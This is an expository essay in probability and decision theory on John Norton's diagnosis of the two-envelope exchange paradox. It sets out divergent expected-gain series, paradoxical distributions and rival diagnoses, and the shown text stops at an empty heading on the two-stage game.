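# Norton's diagnosis of the two-envelope exchange paradox

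## The game, the argument for swapping, and improper priors

The two-envelope paradox, or exchange paradox, is a puzzle in probability and decision theory in which a short calculation seems to show that anyone holding one of two sealed envelopes should trade it for the other, although nothing distinguishes the two. The mathematician Maurice Kraitchik described a precursor in the early 1940s, in which two men bet on whose necktie is finer and each reasons that the bet favours him. The economist Barry Nalebuff popularized the envelope version in the late 1980s, and philosophers, statisticians and economists have argued about it ever since. Hardly anyone defends the advice to swap, but they disagree about which step of the reasoning is wrong.

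The main version of the game discussed here comes from the philosopher of science John D. Norton (1998), in *When the Sum of Our Expectations Fails Us*. A referee puts a randomly chosen amount in one envelope and twice that amount in another, shuffles them, and hands one to each of two players, so each player is equally likely to get the larger amount. The players may swap before opening their envelopes. If you are one of the players, A is the amount in your envelope and B is the amount in the other. We assume that every extra dollar is worth as much to you as the last.

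Now suppose that A is x dollars. Then B is either 2x or x/2. The shuffle was fair, so each possibility seems to have probability 1/2, and the average gain from swapping is

(1/2)(2x − x) + (1/2)(x/2 − x) = x/4.

If you hold $16, for instance, you stand to gain $16 or lose $8, for an average gain of $4. The average gain is positive whatever amount x you hold, so it seems you don't need to look inside before deciding.

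The other player can reason the same way. She holds some amount y, your envelope contains 2y or y/2, and she expects to gain y/4 by swapping. But whatever you gain from a swap, she loses, so you cannot both expect to profit. The statistician Richard Gill (2020), in *Anna Karenina and The Two Envelopes Problem*, sets out the argument in twelve steps and adds that, absurdly, once you have swapped, by the same reasoning you should swap back, and so on indefinitely.

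Norton reduces the paradox to a tension between two claims:

- Claim (i): for each fixed amount in your envelope, swapping has a positive expected gain.
- Claim (ii): the game is symmetric, so swapping cannot systematically favour either player.

Each claim looks hard to deny. But if you would gain on average at $1, $2, $4 and every other amount, it is natural to conclude that you would gain on average overall, which claim (ii) rules out.

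### Expected values and infinite series

The expected value of an uncertain quantity is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its probability. The figure x/4 is a conditional expected gain, the expected value of B − A given that your envelope holds x. The unconditional expected gain from swapping is the probability-weighted sum of B − A over all possible contents of the two envelopes. If there are infinitely many possible contents, that sum is an infinite series, whose value has to be defined.

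The standard definition uses partial sums, the totals of the first so many terms. For 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... the partial sums are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. They come as close to 1 as one likes and stay there, so the series converges and its sum is 1. For

1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ...

the partial sums are 1, 0, 1, 0, without end. They settle nowhere, and the series has no sum. Brackets can hide this. Write it as (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + ... and it looks like a string of zeros that adds up to 0. Write it as 1 − (1 − 1) − (1 − 1) − ... and it looks like 1. Neither answer is right, because the brackets merely skip over every other partial sum.

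A series is absolutely convergent if it still converges when all its terms are made positive, and its sum is then the same in every order and grouping. An example is 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/8 − .... A conditionally convergent series converges in its given order but not absolutely. The usual example is 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ..., whose sum is about 0.69. If its terms are reordered so that two positive terms come before each negative one, giving 1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 + ..., the sum becomes about 1.04. The series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ... does not converge even in its given order.

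Ackermans (2025) notes in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox* that the textbook definition of an expected value requires absolute convergence. The possible outcomes of a gamble come in no particular order, so its expected value should not depend on the order in which they are added. A common extension allows an infinite expected value when the positive terms sum to infinity but the negative terms have a finite sum. If both sums are infinite, the expected value is undefined.

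### What the one-half requires

The oldest serious diagnosis concerns the probability of 1/2. A fair shuffle guarantees that you are as likely to hold the smaller amount as the larger. But the argument for swapping assumes that this remains true given any particular amount x in your envelope, which the shuffle does not guarantee.

Nalebuff's *The Other Person's Envelope is Always Greener* (1989) illustrates the difference with a variant in which the referee fills an envelope for Ali and then tosses a coin to decide whether Baba's will hold double or half as much. If Ali finds $10, Baba has $20 or $5 with equal probability because of the coin toss, and Ali would gain $2.50 on average from a trade that Baba had to accept. But if Baba finds $20, Ali has $10 or $40, with probabilities that depend on how the referee chose Ali's amount. In the shuffled game, the probabilities for both players also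 depend on how the referee chose the amounts.

Suppose that, whatever amount your envelope holds, the other is equally likely to hold half or double that amount. Let q(x) be the probability that your envelope holds x and the other 2x. Because of the shuffle, this is also the probability that yours holds 2x and the other x. If you hold $16, the possible states are ($16, $8), which has probability q(8), and ($16, $32), which has probability q(16). Half and double are equally likely only if q(8) = q(16). The same reasoning gives q(16) = q(32) at $32, q(32) = q(64) at $64, and so on without end, so infinitely many pairs must have the same probability. The total over these pairs is zero if that probability is zero and infinite if it is positive. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so no ordinary distribution fits. An assignment whose total is not 1 is called an improper distribution, or an improper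 prior when it represents what someone believes before seeing any evidence.

Gill proves, without relying on doubling, that although the shuffle is independent of the smaller of the two amounts, it cannot also be independent of the amount in your hand. The proof rescales all amounts onto a bounded scale that keeps their order, so that every average is finite. When you hold the larger amount, your average on this scale is higher than the other player's. By symmetry, her average in those cases equals yours when you hold the smaller amount. Your average is therefore higher when you hold the larger amount than when you hold the smaller, so the amount in your hand must carry some information about which envelope you have.

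This disposes of the x/4 calculation as a rule for every amount, and many writers have thought that it disposes of the paradox too.

### Bounded amounts, and a proof that failed

Jackson, Menzies and Oppy (1994), in *The Two Envelope 'Paradox'*, discuss the puzzle on the assumption that the world contains only a finite amount of money. Suppose no envelope can hold more than $16, and the four pairs $1 and $2, $2 and $4, $4 and $8, and $8 and $16 are equally likely. If you hold $2, $4 or $8, the original calculation is correct, and swapping gains you a quarter of what you hold on average. If you hold $1, you are certain to gain $1, and if you hold $16, you are certain to lose $8. You hold $16 one time in eight, so that loss reduces the expected gain by $1. The gains at the other amounts, weighted by their probabilities, total $1, so the expected gain from swapping is zero. Clark and Shackel,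 in *The Two-envelope Paradox* (2000), show that this holds for any distribution with an upper limit, since every gain is matched by an equally probable loss of the same size.

A limit has an even stronger effect if the players may look in their envelopes first and both must agree to trade. Nalebuff traces the argument for this to the economist Hal Varian and gives it in a graduate student's words. It also applies to the $16 game. Nobody holding $16 will trade, so a player with $8 knows that any willing partner must have $4, and refuses too. For the same reason, the player with $4 refuses, and then the player with $2. Only a player with $1 still wants to trade, and the partner, who has $2, will not.

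The paradox needs only a game that is possible in principle, so a cap on the world's money does not resolve it. Castell and Batens (1994) accepted this in *The Two Envelope Paradox* and addressed the unbounded case. Any proper distribution has to taper off eventually, which suggests that when one envelope holds a large amount, the other is more likely to hold the smaller sum. They offered a proof that the tapering always defeats the argument for swapping, so that only an improper distribution can produce the paradox.

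In *The Two-Envelope Paradox*, an unpublished paper from 1994, the philosopher David Chalmers explains that Castell and Batens's proof is off by a factor of 2. Suppose the referee draws the smaller amount from a continuous range with probability density g, and you hold n dollars, give or take a few cents. If yours is the smaller amount, the referee drew a number within a few cents of n. If yours is the larger, the referee drew a number near n/2, and the interval around n/2 that doubles into yours is only half as wide. The odds that the other envelope holds double rather than half are therefore 2g(n) to g(n/2), whereas Castell and Batens used g(n) to g(n/2).

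The correction matters because a swap does not need even odds to be favourable. It gains n or loses n/2, so the odds of doubling only have to be better than 1 to 2. On the mistaken formula, the density would have to keep more than half its height each time the amount doubled. It would then fall more slowly than 1/x, so its total would be infinite. On the correct formula, it only has to keep more than a quarter, so it can fall faster than 1/x as long as it falls more slowly than 1/x². Chalmers uses such a density, proportional to 1/x^1.5 above some minimum, which is proper because its total is finite. Near the minimum, the other envelope is certain to hold double what you hold. Above that range, it holds on average about 1.12 times as much as yours.

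### Norton's distribution

Norton builds his own example from whole powers of 2, where there are no intervals to compare. The possible pairs are (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 4), (4, 2), (4, 8), (8, 4) and so on upwards, with your amount written first. There is a minimum of $1 and no maximum. The states (2^n, 2^(n+1)) and (2^(n+1), 2^n) each have probability

p_n = (1/2)(1 − k)k^n, with k between 1/2 and 1.

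Each step up the ladder multiplies the probability by k. The total probability over all steps, counting both states at each, is (1 − k)(1 + k + k² + ...). This equals 1 for any k below 1, so the distribution is proper.

If you hold 2^n dollars, and more than the minimum, the other envelope contains half as much with probability p_(n−1)/(p_(n−1) + p_n), which simplifies to 1/(1 + k). It contains double with probability k/(1 + k). The conditional expected gain is

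2^n · k/(1 + k) − 2^(n−1) · 1/(1 + k) = 2^(n−1) · (2k − 1)/(1 + k).

This is positive exactly when k is greater than 1/2. Ackermans proves the general condition behind that threshold. For whole-dollar amounts, swapping is favourable at every amount you might hold if and only if each possible value of the smaller sum is more than half as probable as the value half its size. The probabilities must still shrink, but by less than half at each doubling.

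When k = 2/3, you can generate the game with a coin that lands tails two times in three. You toss it until it lands heads, count the tails, and put 2 to that power in dollars in one envelope and double that in the other. If you hold $16, the other envelope holds $8 with probability 3/5 and $32 with probability 2/5. You are more likely to lose than to win by swapping, but you would lose $8 or win $16, so your average gain is (2/5)(16) − (3/5)(8) = $1.60. At every amount above the minimum, the average gain is a tenth of what you hold.

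| You hold | Probability | Other envelope | Conditional expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.167 | $2 for certain | $1.00 |
| $2 | 0.278 | $1 (3/5) or $4 (2/5) | $0.20 |
| $4 | 0.185 | $2 (3/5) or $8 (2/5) | $0.40 |
| $8 | 0.123 | $4 (3/5) or $16 (2/5) | $0.80 |
| $16 | 0.082 | $8 (3/5) or $32 (2/5) | $1.60 |

Norton credits Nalebuff's 1989 column and a 1994 note by the mathematician Elliot Linzer with earlier examples of such a case. Nalebuff's distribution appears to be Norton's with k = 1/√2. Nalebuff calculated that it leaves the players indifferent, but this looks like a slip, because with that k they gain about 12 per cent by swapping, the same as with Chalmers' density. Linzer's distribution seems to correspond to k = 2/3, as does the discrete example in Broome (1995), *The two-envelope paradox*, which was written to show that the puzzle can arise even with a proper prior. Gill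 works through Broome's numbers but gives 3/5 as the chance of doubling, when it is the chance of halving.

A proper distribution with a positive conditional expected gain at every amount is called a paradoxical distribution, and the existence of even one shows that the improper-prior diagnosis is incomplete. Half and double are no longer equally likely, and the expected gain is no longer x/4, but claim (i) still holds at every amount. Claim (ii) also holds, because each state has the same probability as its mirror image. The other player can draw up the same table for her own envelope and find a gain in every row.

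## Norton's argument that the expected gain has no value

In the k = 2/3 game, swapping has a positive expected gain whatever amount you hold, but the deal favours neither player. Norton argues that these facts are compatible. The advantage at each fixed amount is real, but it does not carry over to an unopened envelope, because the infinite sum that would combine the separate advantages has no value.

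### Gains at a known amount

If you hold $16, you gain $1.60 on average by swapping, and Norton regards that calculation as inescapable. Supposing that you hold $16 breaks the symmetry of the game, so the gain only seems to conflict with it. Your amount is fixed, while the other player could have either $8 or $32. If you opened your envelope and announced the $16, she could do the same calculation and find that a swap would cost her $1.60 on average.

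Now suppose that you peek and see $16 while she peeks and sees $32, and neither of you knows what the other has seen. Norton's claim is that you can both rightly expect to gain. The frequencies over many plays show how. On average, 729 plays of the game include

- 36 in which you hold $16 and she holds $8,
- 24 in which you hold $16 and she holds $32,
- 16 in which you hold $64 and she holds $32.

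If you swap whenever you hold $16, you lose $8 in each of 36 plays and gain $16 in each of 24, a profit of $96 over 60 plays, or $1.60 a play. If she swaps whenever she holds $32, she loses $16 in each of 24 plays and gains $32 in each of 16, a profit of $128 over 40 plays, or $3.20 a play. The two averages share only the 24 plays in which you hold $16 and she holds $32, and in those your gain is her loss. The rest of each average comes from plays that the other leaves out.

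### The sum for an unopened envelope

Before anyone looks, every state of the game counts, and each contributes its gain or loss multiplied by its probability. With k = 2/3, the states ($1, $2) and ($2, $1) have probability 1/6 each, and a swap gains or loses $1. The states ($2, $4) and ($4, $2) have probability 1/9 each, with $2 at stake, and the next two have probability 2/27, with $4 at stake. The expected gain from swapping is therefore

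1/6 − 1/6 + 2/9 − 2/9 + 8/27 − 8/27 + ...

Each step up doubles the stake but reduces the probability by only a third, so the terms in each pair are 4/3 the size of those in the pair before. The partial sums are 1/6, 0, 2/9, 0, 8/27, 0 and so on. They return to zero after every second term, and the values in between grow, reaching $2.22 in the tenth pair and $39.42 in the twentieth. The partial sums never approach a single value, so the series has no sum. Norton likens it to 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ..., though here the swings also grow.

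Each argument in the paradox corresponds to a way of adding these terms. Someone who reasons from symmetry groups them by pair of envelopes:

(1/6 − 1/6) + (2/9 − 2/9) + (8/27 − 8/27) + ... = 0.

On this reckoning, a swap is worth nothing on average.

The argument for swapping starts from the amount in your own envelope. If you hold $2, you either lose $1 or gain $2, so those two terms belong together:

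1/6 + (−1/6 + 2/9) + (−2/9 + 8/27) + ... = 1/6 + 1/18 + 2/27 + ...

Each term in the sum is the expected gain conditional on an amount, multiplied by the probability of that amount. For $2, the expected gain is $0.20 and the probability is 5/18, so the term is 1/18. Each later term is 4/3 times the one before it, so the sum diverges to plus infinity.

The other player reasons from the amount in her envelope. If she holds $2, you hold $1 or $4, so a swap gains you $1 or loses you $2. Grouped by her amount, your expected gain becomes

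−1/6 + (1/6 − 2/9) + (2/9 − 8/27) + ... = −1/6 − 1/18 − 2/27 − ...,

which falls to minus infinity. She concludes that she would profit at your expense.

Norton describes all three calculations as groupings, but the last one also requires reordering the terms. Grouping by pair of envelopes keeps only the even-numbered partial sums, which are all zero, and grouping by your own amount keeps only the odd-numbered ones, which are 1/6, 2/9, 8/27 and so on. Brackets alone can't produce a negative total, because no partial sum of the original series is negative. To reach the other player's total, you first have to exchange the two terms in each pair, so that the series begins −1/6 + 1/6 − 2/9 + 2/9, and then insert the brackets. This doesn't make your total more legitimate than hers, because it depends on our having listed ($1, $2) before ($2, $1). In the opposite order, your calculation would need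 the exchange and hers would need only brackets.

Norton concludes that all three totals, including zero, are illusions. The argument from symmetry is therefore as fallacious as the other two when it is used to calculate the expected gain. "Whatever definite amount I hold, I would gain on average" does not imply "I would gain on average", because the second statement is about a weighted sum that does not exist.

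Chalmers (2002), in *The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox*, explains that when the positive terms of a series and its negative terms both add up to infinity, one can always regroup the series into positive terms only, or into negative terms only. In the envelope game, fixing your amount gives only positive terms, and fixing the other player's amount gives only negative terms.

### No sum, or a sum that depends on the order

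An expected gain can also lack a definite value because its series is conditionally convergent. The series for the k = 2/3 game, by contrast, does not converge in any order, because infinitely many of its terms are at least 1/6.

Norton's diagnosis covers both kinds, and his paper includes a game of the conditionally convergent kind. The probabilities stay the same, but the envelopes now hold neighbouring amounts from the list $1, $1.50, $3, $4.125 and so on, which he chose so that the weighted gains shrink towards zero. For k = 2/3, the series is

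1/12 − 1/12 + 1/6 − 1/6 + 1/12 − 1/12 + 1/18 − 1/18 + ...,

and from the second pair onwards the terms are 1/6 divided by 1, 2, 3 and so on. In this order the sum is 0. If you take two gains for every loss, it becomes about 0.12. The series does not converge absolutely, so the expected gain is undefined in this game too.

### Why finite averages prevent the paradox

None of this can happen if the average amount in each envelope is finite. Neither envelope holds a negative amount, so |B − A| is never more than A + B. Since the average of A + B is finite, the average of |B − A| is finite too. The series for the expected gain therefore converges absolutely, and every order and grouping gives the same total. Grouping by pair of envelopes gives 0, so grouping by your own amount must also give 0. The conditional expected gains then cannot all be positive, so every paradoxical distribution has an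 infinite average amount.

When one envelope holds double the other, the boundary is exact. The difference is always a third of the total, so its average is infinite whenever the average total is. The expected gain is therefore defined if the average amount is finite and undefined if it is not. Norton's formula shows both sides of the boundary if k is also allowed to be 1/2 or less:

| k | Expected gain as a series | By pair | By your amount | By her amount |
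|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 − 1/3 + 2/9 − 2/9 + ... | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 − 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/4 + ... | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| 2/3 | 1/6 − 1/6 + 2/9 − 2/9 + ... | 0 | +∞ | −∞ |

At k = 1/3 the amounts still have no upper limit, but their average is finite. A swap gains you $1 if you hold $1 and loses on average at every higher amount, and the losses exactly cancel the gain. At k = 1/2 the average is infinite, and the expected gain is undefined because its series is a quarter of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + .... The distribution is not paradoxical, however, since a swap is favourable at $1 and exactly fair at every other amount. This is a counterexample to Ackermans's claim that the expected gain is undefined if and only if swapping is favourable at every amount, although every paradoxical distribution does have an undefined expected gain.

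The link between the paradox and infinite averages predates 1998. In 1989, Nalebuff proved that players who always want to trade must have unbounded expected utility. He also reports a simpler argument from the economist John Geanakoplos. If both players would trade whatever they saw, they should be willing to trade before looking. But they then share the same beliefs about the envelopes, and if those beliefs gave each envelope a well-defined expected utility, the players would have to agree on what each was worth. Linzer's note had also connected the paradox with divergent expectations.

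Norton credits both and fairly describes his own contribution as a detailed reconstruction of how the divergence produces the paradox. The reconstruction matters because an infinite average for each envelope does not explain why the two players reach opposite conclusions. *Paradoxes For Probability*, Norton's 2021 teaching chapter, compares the exchange paradox with the St. Petersburg game, in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads and the prize starts at $2 and doubles with every further toss. Each possible length of game adds $1 to the expected prize, which is therefore infinite. That value is awkward but definite, whereas the expected gain from swapping envelopes is the difference between two such infinite quantities and has no value.

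Others have only compared the infinite expectations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tacitly Infinite Decision Problems* rejects the argument for swapping because both envelopes have infinite expected utility, so neither has more than the other. This is correct but does not explain the opposite totals. According to Clark and Shackel, Arntzenius and McCarthy's *The two envelope paradox and infinite expectations* (1997), published the year before Norton's paper, appears to have treated the overall gain as a series that oscillates without a sum, so Norton was probably not the first to see that the series diverges. His distinctive step was to match the rival recommendations with different ways of summing the series.

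### What tells you not to swap

If the expected gain is undefined, the argument for swapping fails, and so does the calculation that seemed to show a swap was worth exactly nothing. Norton's reason for indifference depends on neither. Each state has the same probability as its mirror image, so swapping unopened envelopes doesn't change the probability that yours holds any given amount. Your chance of ending up with at least $16 is about 25 per cent whether you swap or not, and the median amount is $4 either way. Any measure of desirability that depends only on these probabilities is therefore the same for both options.

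Norton suggests two ways to get a number for the expected gain, and both give 0. One is to ignore states so improbable that you feel sure they won't occur. Mirror-image states have equal probability, so any such cutoff removes both or neither, and the gains and losses in the finitely many remaining pairs cancel. The other is to value money on a scale that rises more slowly than the dollar amount. For example, if each doubling counts as one unit, you are equally likely to gain or lose one unit by swapping.

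The problem with the second suggestion is that it makes claim (i) false, which leaves no paradox to explain. On that scale, a player with $16 should expect to lose by swapping, because halving is more likely than doubling. In his later chapter, Norton rejects a similar treatment of the St. Petersburg game because it changes the problem. In the 1998 paper, though, he uses the rescaled values only to illustrate that well-behaved measures give the same verdict as symmetry.

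The argument needs the premise that an envelope's worth depends only on how probable each amount is. Norton doesn't defend this premise at length. It seems hard to deny here, since anyone who denied it would have to prefer one sealed envelope to another with identical prospects. But it has to be added to the rule of maximizing expected value, which doesn't rank the envelopes when the expected gain is undefined.

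Norton also argues that you can turn the advantage at each fixed amount into a winning strategy, but only if the play becomes asymmetric. Suppose you may cancel every game except those in which your envelope holds $16. If you then always swap, you gain $1.60 a game on average, while the only games that count for the other player are those in which she has $8 or $32.

Alternatively, suppose you cancel only the games in which your envelope holds more than $512. With k = 2/3, you gain about $2.27 on average in each game that counts. The whole profit comes from the state in which you hold $512 and she holds $1,024, because you cancel the game when those amounts are swapped. Every other state that counts has a mirror image that also counts, so their gains and losses offset each other.

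In Norton's third strategy, all games count, but you look in your envelope and swap only if you find $16. This earns you about 13 cents a play if the other player always agrees to trade. He notes that you could choose any other set of amounts. If you swap at every amount up to $512, you gain $2.22 a play, and if you raise the limit to $524,288, you gain $39.42. These gains are the partial sums of the series grouped by your own amount, and they grow without bound as the limit rises. But if you remove the limit, you swap every time, and you are exactly as likely to end up with each amount as you were without the strategy.

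### The checkerboard and the algebra

The 2021 chapter presents the same diagnosis with simpler numbers. Norton begins with an infinite checkerboard whose squares carry +1 and −1 alternately, and asks for the total. Adding neighbouring squares in pairs gives 0. Adding up each diagonal in turn, starting from the corner, gives 1, −2, 3, −4, 5, .... Bracketed as 1 + (−2 + 3) + (−4 + 5) + ..., these sum to plus infinity, but bracketed as (1 − 2) + (3 − 4) + ..., they sum to minus infinity. Without brackets, the partial sums are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, .... (The chapter has them alternating between 1 and −1, a slip that does not affect the conclusion.) The board is a useful illustration because its squares, like the possible outcomes of a gamble, come in no particular order.

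For the envelopes, Norton returns to equally probable pairs and gives each state the same infinitesimal probability ε. The expected gain is then ε(1 − 1 + 2 − 2 + 4 − 4 + ...), and the three ways of adding again give 0, plus infinity and minus infinity. Norton admits that this shortcut is, strictly speaking, impermissible and refers readers to the 1998 paper for the careful version. The shortcut is easier to follow, but if it were the only argument, the improper distribution could still be the cause of the paradox.

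Norton adds that other ways of summing can produce "any result at all". This is too strong for the series in the chapter, because if the running total settles on a finite number, that number has to be 0. Once you have included both 1s, both 2s and both 4s, they cancel, and the other terms you have added sum to a multiple of 8. As you include more pairs, the running total must be a multiple of 16, then of 32, and so on. Norton's diagnosis still holds, since the infinite totals conflict with the total of zero.

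The chapter ends with a new argument for indifference. Call the players' gains from swapping gain 1 and gain 2. Norton writes

gain 1 = gain 2 (from symmetry),

gain 1 + gain 2 = 0 (because the game is zero sum),

and concludes that both gains are 0.

For this to work, "gain" must mean the same thing in both equations. It cannot mean the actual gain in a single play, because one player then wins what the other loses, which makes the first equation false. If it means the expected gain, the equations assume that this number exists, which Norton has denied. The same kind of algebra gives a value to 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + .... If the sum is S, the terms after the first 1 sum to −S, so S = 1 − S and S = 1/2. But the series has no sum, and the algebra shows only what the sum would be if the series had one that obeyed the usual rules.

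Ackermans proves the corresponding conditional statement for the envelopes: if the expected gain is defined, it is 0. By symmetry, both players have the same expected gain, but one player's must also be the negative of the other's. A finite value c must therefore equal −c, so it is 0, and an infinite value is impossible because plus infinity does not equal minus infinity. In the k = 2/3 game the expected gain is undefined, so the theorem does not establish the value of 0 that Norton's algebra seems to give.

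The argument is stronger without numbers. By symmetry, if swapping unopened envelopes is to your advantage, it is to the other player's advantage too. But it cannot be to the advantage of both if they have the same information, as they do while the envelopes are sealed, so it is to the advantage of neither. The condition is needed because the players who saw $16 and $32 could both rightly expect to gain. However, the argument shows only that swapping is not better than keeping your envelope. Norton needs the 1998 argument, that a swap leaves the probability of every amount unchanged, to conclude that the two options are equally good.

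## Rival diagnoses: infinity, dominance and the right way to sum

Norton accepts that swapping is favourable for every known amount, but he rejects the inference that it is favourable when the envelope is unopened, because the sum needed to support that inference does not exist. Other writers place the mistake earlier, in the calculation for a known amount, or later, in the choice between several sums that they think do exist. Chalmers at first denied that there was any contradiction to explain.

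### The meaning of "x"

The original calculation uses x for an unknown amount. Schwitzgebel and Dever (2004), in *Using Variables Within the Expectation Formula*, ask when this is legitimate. Suppose an envelope is equally likely to hold $1, $2, $3 or $4. You may take $3.50, or open the envelope and receive double the contents if they are $1 or $2, and just the contents otherwise. If x stands for the contents, opening seems to be worth (1/2)(2x) + (1/2)x = 1.5x, which is $3.75 because the contents average $2.50. But opening actually pays $3.25 on average, so you should take the $3.50. The formula fails because x averages $1.50 in the cases where it is doubled and $3.50 in the others.

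Schwitzgebel and Dever therefore require the unknown to have the same average in each case the formula distinguishes. The x/4 calculation breaks this rule because your envelope holds, on average, twice as much when it is the larger one as when it is the smaller. If x instead stands for the smaller amount, the rule holds, and each envelope has an expected value of 1.5x.

Mahtani (2024), in *Precis of The Objects of Credence*, starts from the philosophy of language. Someone who doesn't know that George Orwell and Eric Blair are the same man can be confident that Orwell is a writer and doubt that Blair is, so probabilities can depend on how we describe a thing. Mahtani argues that the same applies to the entries in a decision table, and uses a simple version of the two-envelope paradox to support a restriction on acceptable tables. Fusco (2024), in *Diagonal decision theory*, makes clear that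 Mahtani's version is the finite one.

Neither proposal affects paradoxical distributions. In the k = 2/3 game, the average gain at $16 comes from the amounts $8, $16 and $32 and their probabilities, so there is no unknown to misuse. Schwitzgebel and Dever explicitly set infinite averages aside. Ackermans adds that Mahtani's restriction would allow even the original fallacy if the average were infinite, because your envelope would then have the same infinite average whether it was the larger or the smaller.

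### From strange infinities to a false principle

Broome connected the envelope paradox with the St Petersburg game and concluded in 1995 that nobody had yet solved the paradox satisfactorily. Both need prizes with an infinite average, but the puzzles differ. The St Petersburg puzzle is that hardly anyone would pay a huge sum for a prize of infinite expected value. Clark and Shackel show that the envelope paradox does not depend on valuing such a prize. If you keep neither envelope, and a swap merely pays you what you would have gained or charges you what you would have lost, the argument for swapping is as tempting as before. This fits Norton's distinction between an infinite expected value and an undefined one, because the expected value of this side bet is undefined.

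Chalmers, in the unpublished 1994 paper, saw no contradiction once the averages were infinite. Each envelope can be worth 1.12 times the other if both are worth infinity. Any finite amount you find will then be disappointing, which Chalmers called counterintuitive rather than paradoxical. But someone with a sealed envelope still has an argument for swapping it, and the arithmetic of infinity does not show which step is wrong. Chalmers later added a note conceding that the paper resolved only the "numerical" paradox, not the "decision-theoretic" one.

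Chalmers made the correction in 2002 with a game that combines the two-envelope and St Petersburg puzzles. Each envelope holds the prize from a separate St Petersburg game. Suppose you find $1,024 in yours. The other envelope holds less with probability 511/512 and more with probability only 1/1,024. Yet its expected value is infinite, so swapping has an infinite expected gain, as it would whatever amount you found. If that were a reason to swap before looking, you would have an equally good reason to swap back.

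Dominance of expectation fails here. According to this principle, if you divide the possibilities into separate cases and one option has the higher expected value in every case, that option is better overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a version of it "expectation conglomerability" and follows Chalmers in rejecting it when expected values are infinite.

Chalmers' diagnosis is very close to that of Norton, whose 1998 paper had already described the paradox as a failure of dominance of expectation. Both reject the same step, and Chalmers credits Norton with discussing matters close to the false principle. Chalmers' game makes the failure easy to see because it needs no doubling or specially chosen probabilities. Norton's series, in turn, explain the particular totals that each player reaches.

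### A game with three finite totals

Someone who wants to keep the principle could restrict it to games in which the separate gains have a finite total. The k = 2/3 game would then cause no trouble, because its gains, grouped by your own amount, add up to infinity. Clark and Shackel had already closed off this escape in 2000 with a distribution that they credit to Robert Black. Again, p_n is the probability of the state (2^n, 2^(n+1)) and also of its mirror image. The rule is

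2p_0 = 1/6, and 2p_n = p_(n−1) + (1/4)^n for n ≥ 1,

which gives p_0 = 1/12, p_1 = 1/6, p_2 = 11/96, p_3 = 25/384 and so on. The probabilities of all the states add up to 1. Each p_n is more than half the one before, so swapping is favourable at every amount.

| You hold | Probability | Other envelope | Conditional expected gain | Gain × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1/12 | $2 for certain | $1.00 | 1/12 |
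| $2 | 1/4 | $1 (1/3) or $4 (2/3) | $1.00 | 1/4 |
| $4 | 9/32 | $2 (16/27) or $8 (11/27) | $0.44 | 1/8 |
| $8 | 23/128 | $4 (44/69) or $16 (25/69) | $0.35 | 1/16 |

From $2 onwards, the entries in the last column halve at each step, so the column adds up to 1/12 + 1/2 = 7/12, or about 58 cents. The gains and losses total −7/12 when grouped by the amount in the other envelope, and 0 when grouped by pair of envelopes. Clark and Shackel call such cases "best paradoxical", because nobody can dismiss the conflicting totals as infinite. They point out that a continuous distribution in Broome's paper has the same property. For that distribution, the total when grouped by your own amount is about 0.35.

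They argue that only the zero is correct. If you stop the series for your own amount at any point, it includes a gain without the equally probable loss that mirrors it. If it runs up to $8, for example, it includes your gain in the state ($8, $16) but not your loss in ($16, $8). The series for the other envelope has the opposite fault. Mathematicians define the sum of a series by its partial sums, and every partial sum respects the symmetry of the game only if you group by pair.

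The ungrouped series, however, is

1/12 − 1/12 + 1/3 − 1/3 + 11/24 − 11/24 + ...,

with partial sums 1/12, 0, 1/3, 0, 11/24, 0 and so on. Every second one is zero, and the others climb towards 7/12. The series has no sum, so Norton's diagnosis applies here too. Clark and Shackel write out this series themselves but set it aside, on the ground that an expectation with no sum need not be considered. For Norton the missing sum is the solution, whereas Clark and Shackel merely cross one candidate off a list and go on to choose among the rest.

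They also overstate what rearranging the terms can do when they write that such a series can be made to converge to any real number. No rearrangement of this one converges, because its terms approach 7/12 in size rather than zero. Even if the terms are grouped with brackets, the only possible finite totals are whole multiples of 7/12, because as more terms are added, a matching loss eventually cancels each early gain, and the terms still unmatched are all close to 7/12 or −7/12.

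### Which sums count as expected gains

Meacham and Weisberg (2003), in *Clark and Shackel on the Two-Envelope Paradox*, defend a position close to Norton's. They argue that in standard decision theory, an act's expected utility is a sum over individual outcomes and exists only if the series converges absolutely. The series in the paradox does not, so the theory does not rank swapping against keeping. The terms in Clark and Shackel's three series each combine two outcomes, and basing decisions on those series requires justifying a new theory.

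They add that the case for the zero total is circular. Everyone can agree that the complete sum must contain each state's mirror image, but it doesn't follow that mirror-image states must enter the partial sums together, and a defender of 7/12 would deny that they must. And if the symmetry of the game already makes the envelopes equally good, choosing a series that totals zero adds nothing. This second criticism seems right, and Norton's own argument for indifference, that a swap leaves the probability of every amount unchanged, doesn't depend on a series.

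Clark and Shackel, in *Decision Theory, Symmetry and Causal Structure*, reply that a series only has to converge, not to converge absolutely. Their 2000 paper includes a distribution that illustrates the difference. After the first pair of envelopes, the weighted gains and losses are

1/2 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/3 + 1/4 − 1/4 + ...

The average amount in each envelope is infinite, but the series of gains and losses from exchanging converges to 0, so Clark and Shackel conclude that you should be indifferent. If you add the terms in a different order, with two gains before each loss, the same outcomes with the same probabilities give about 0.69. Clark and Shackel concede in their reply that rearranging the terms produces a different series, but nothing in the game makes one order the right one. The textbook definition supports Meacham and Weisberg on this point. They are wrong, though, to write of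 the value to which a series "absolutely converges", since absolute convergence concerns the sizes of the terms, not the value of the sum.

The 7/12 series does not converge even in its given order. Clark and Shackel's better defence is that statisticians routinely calculate an expected value by averaging conditional expected values. This is true, but the theorem that justifies the technique assumes that the overall expected value exists.

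### The two-stage game

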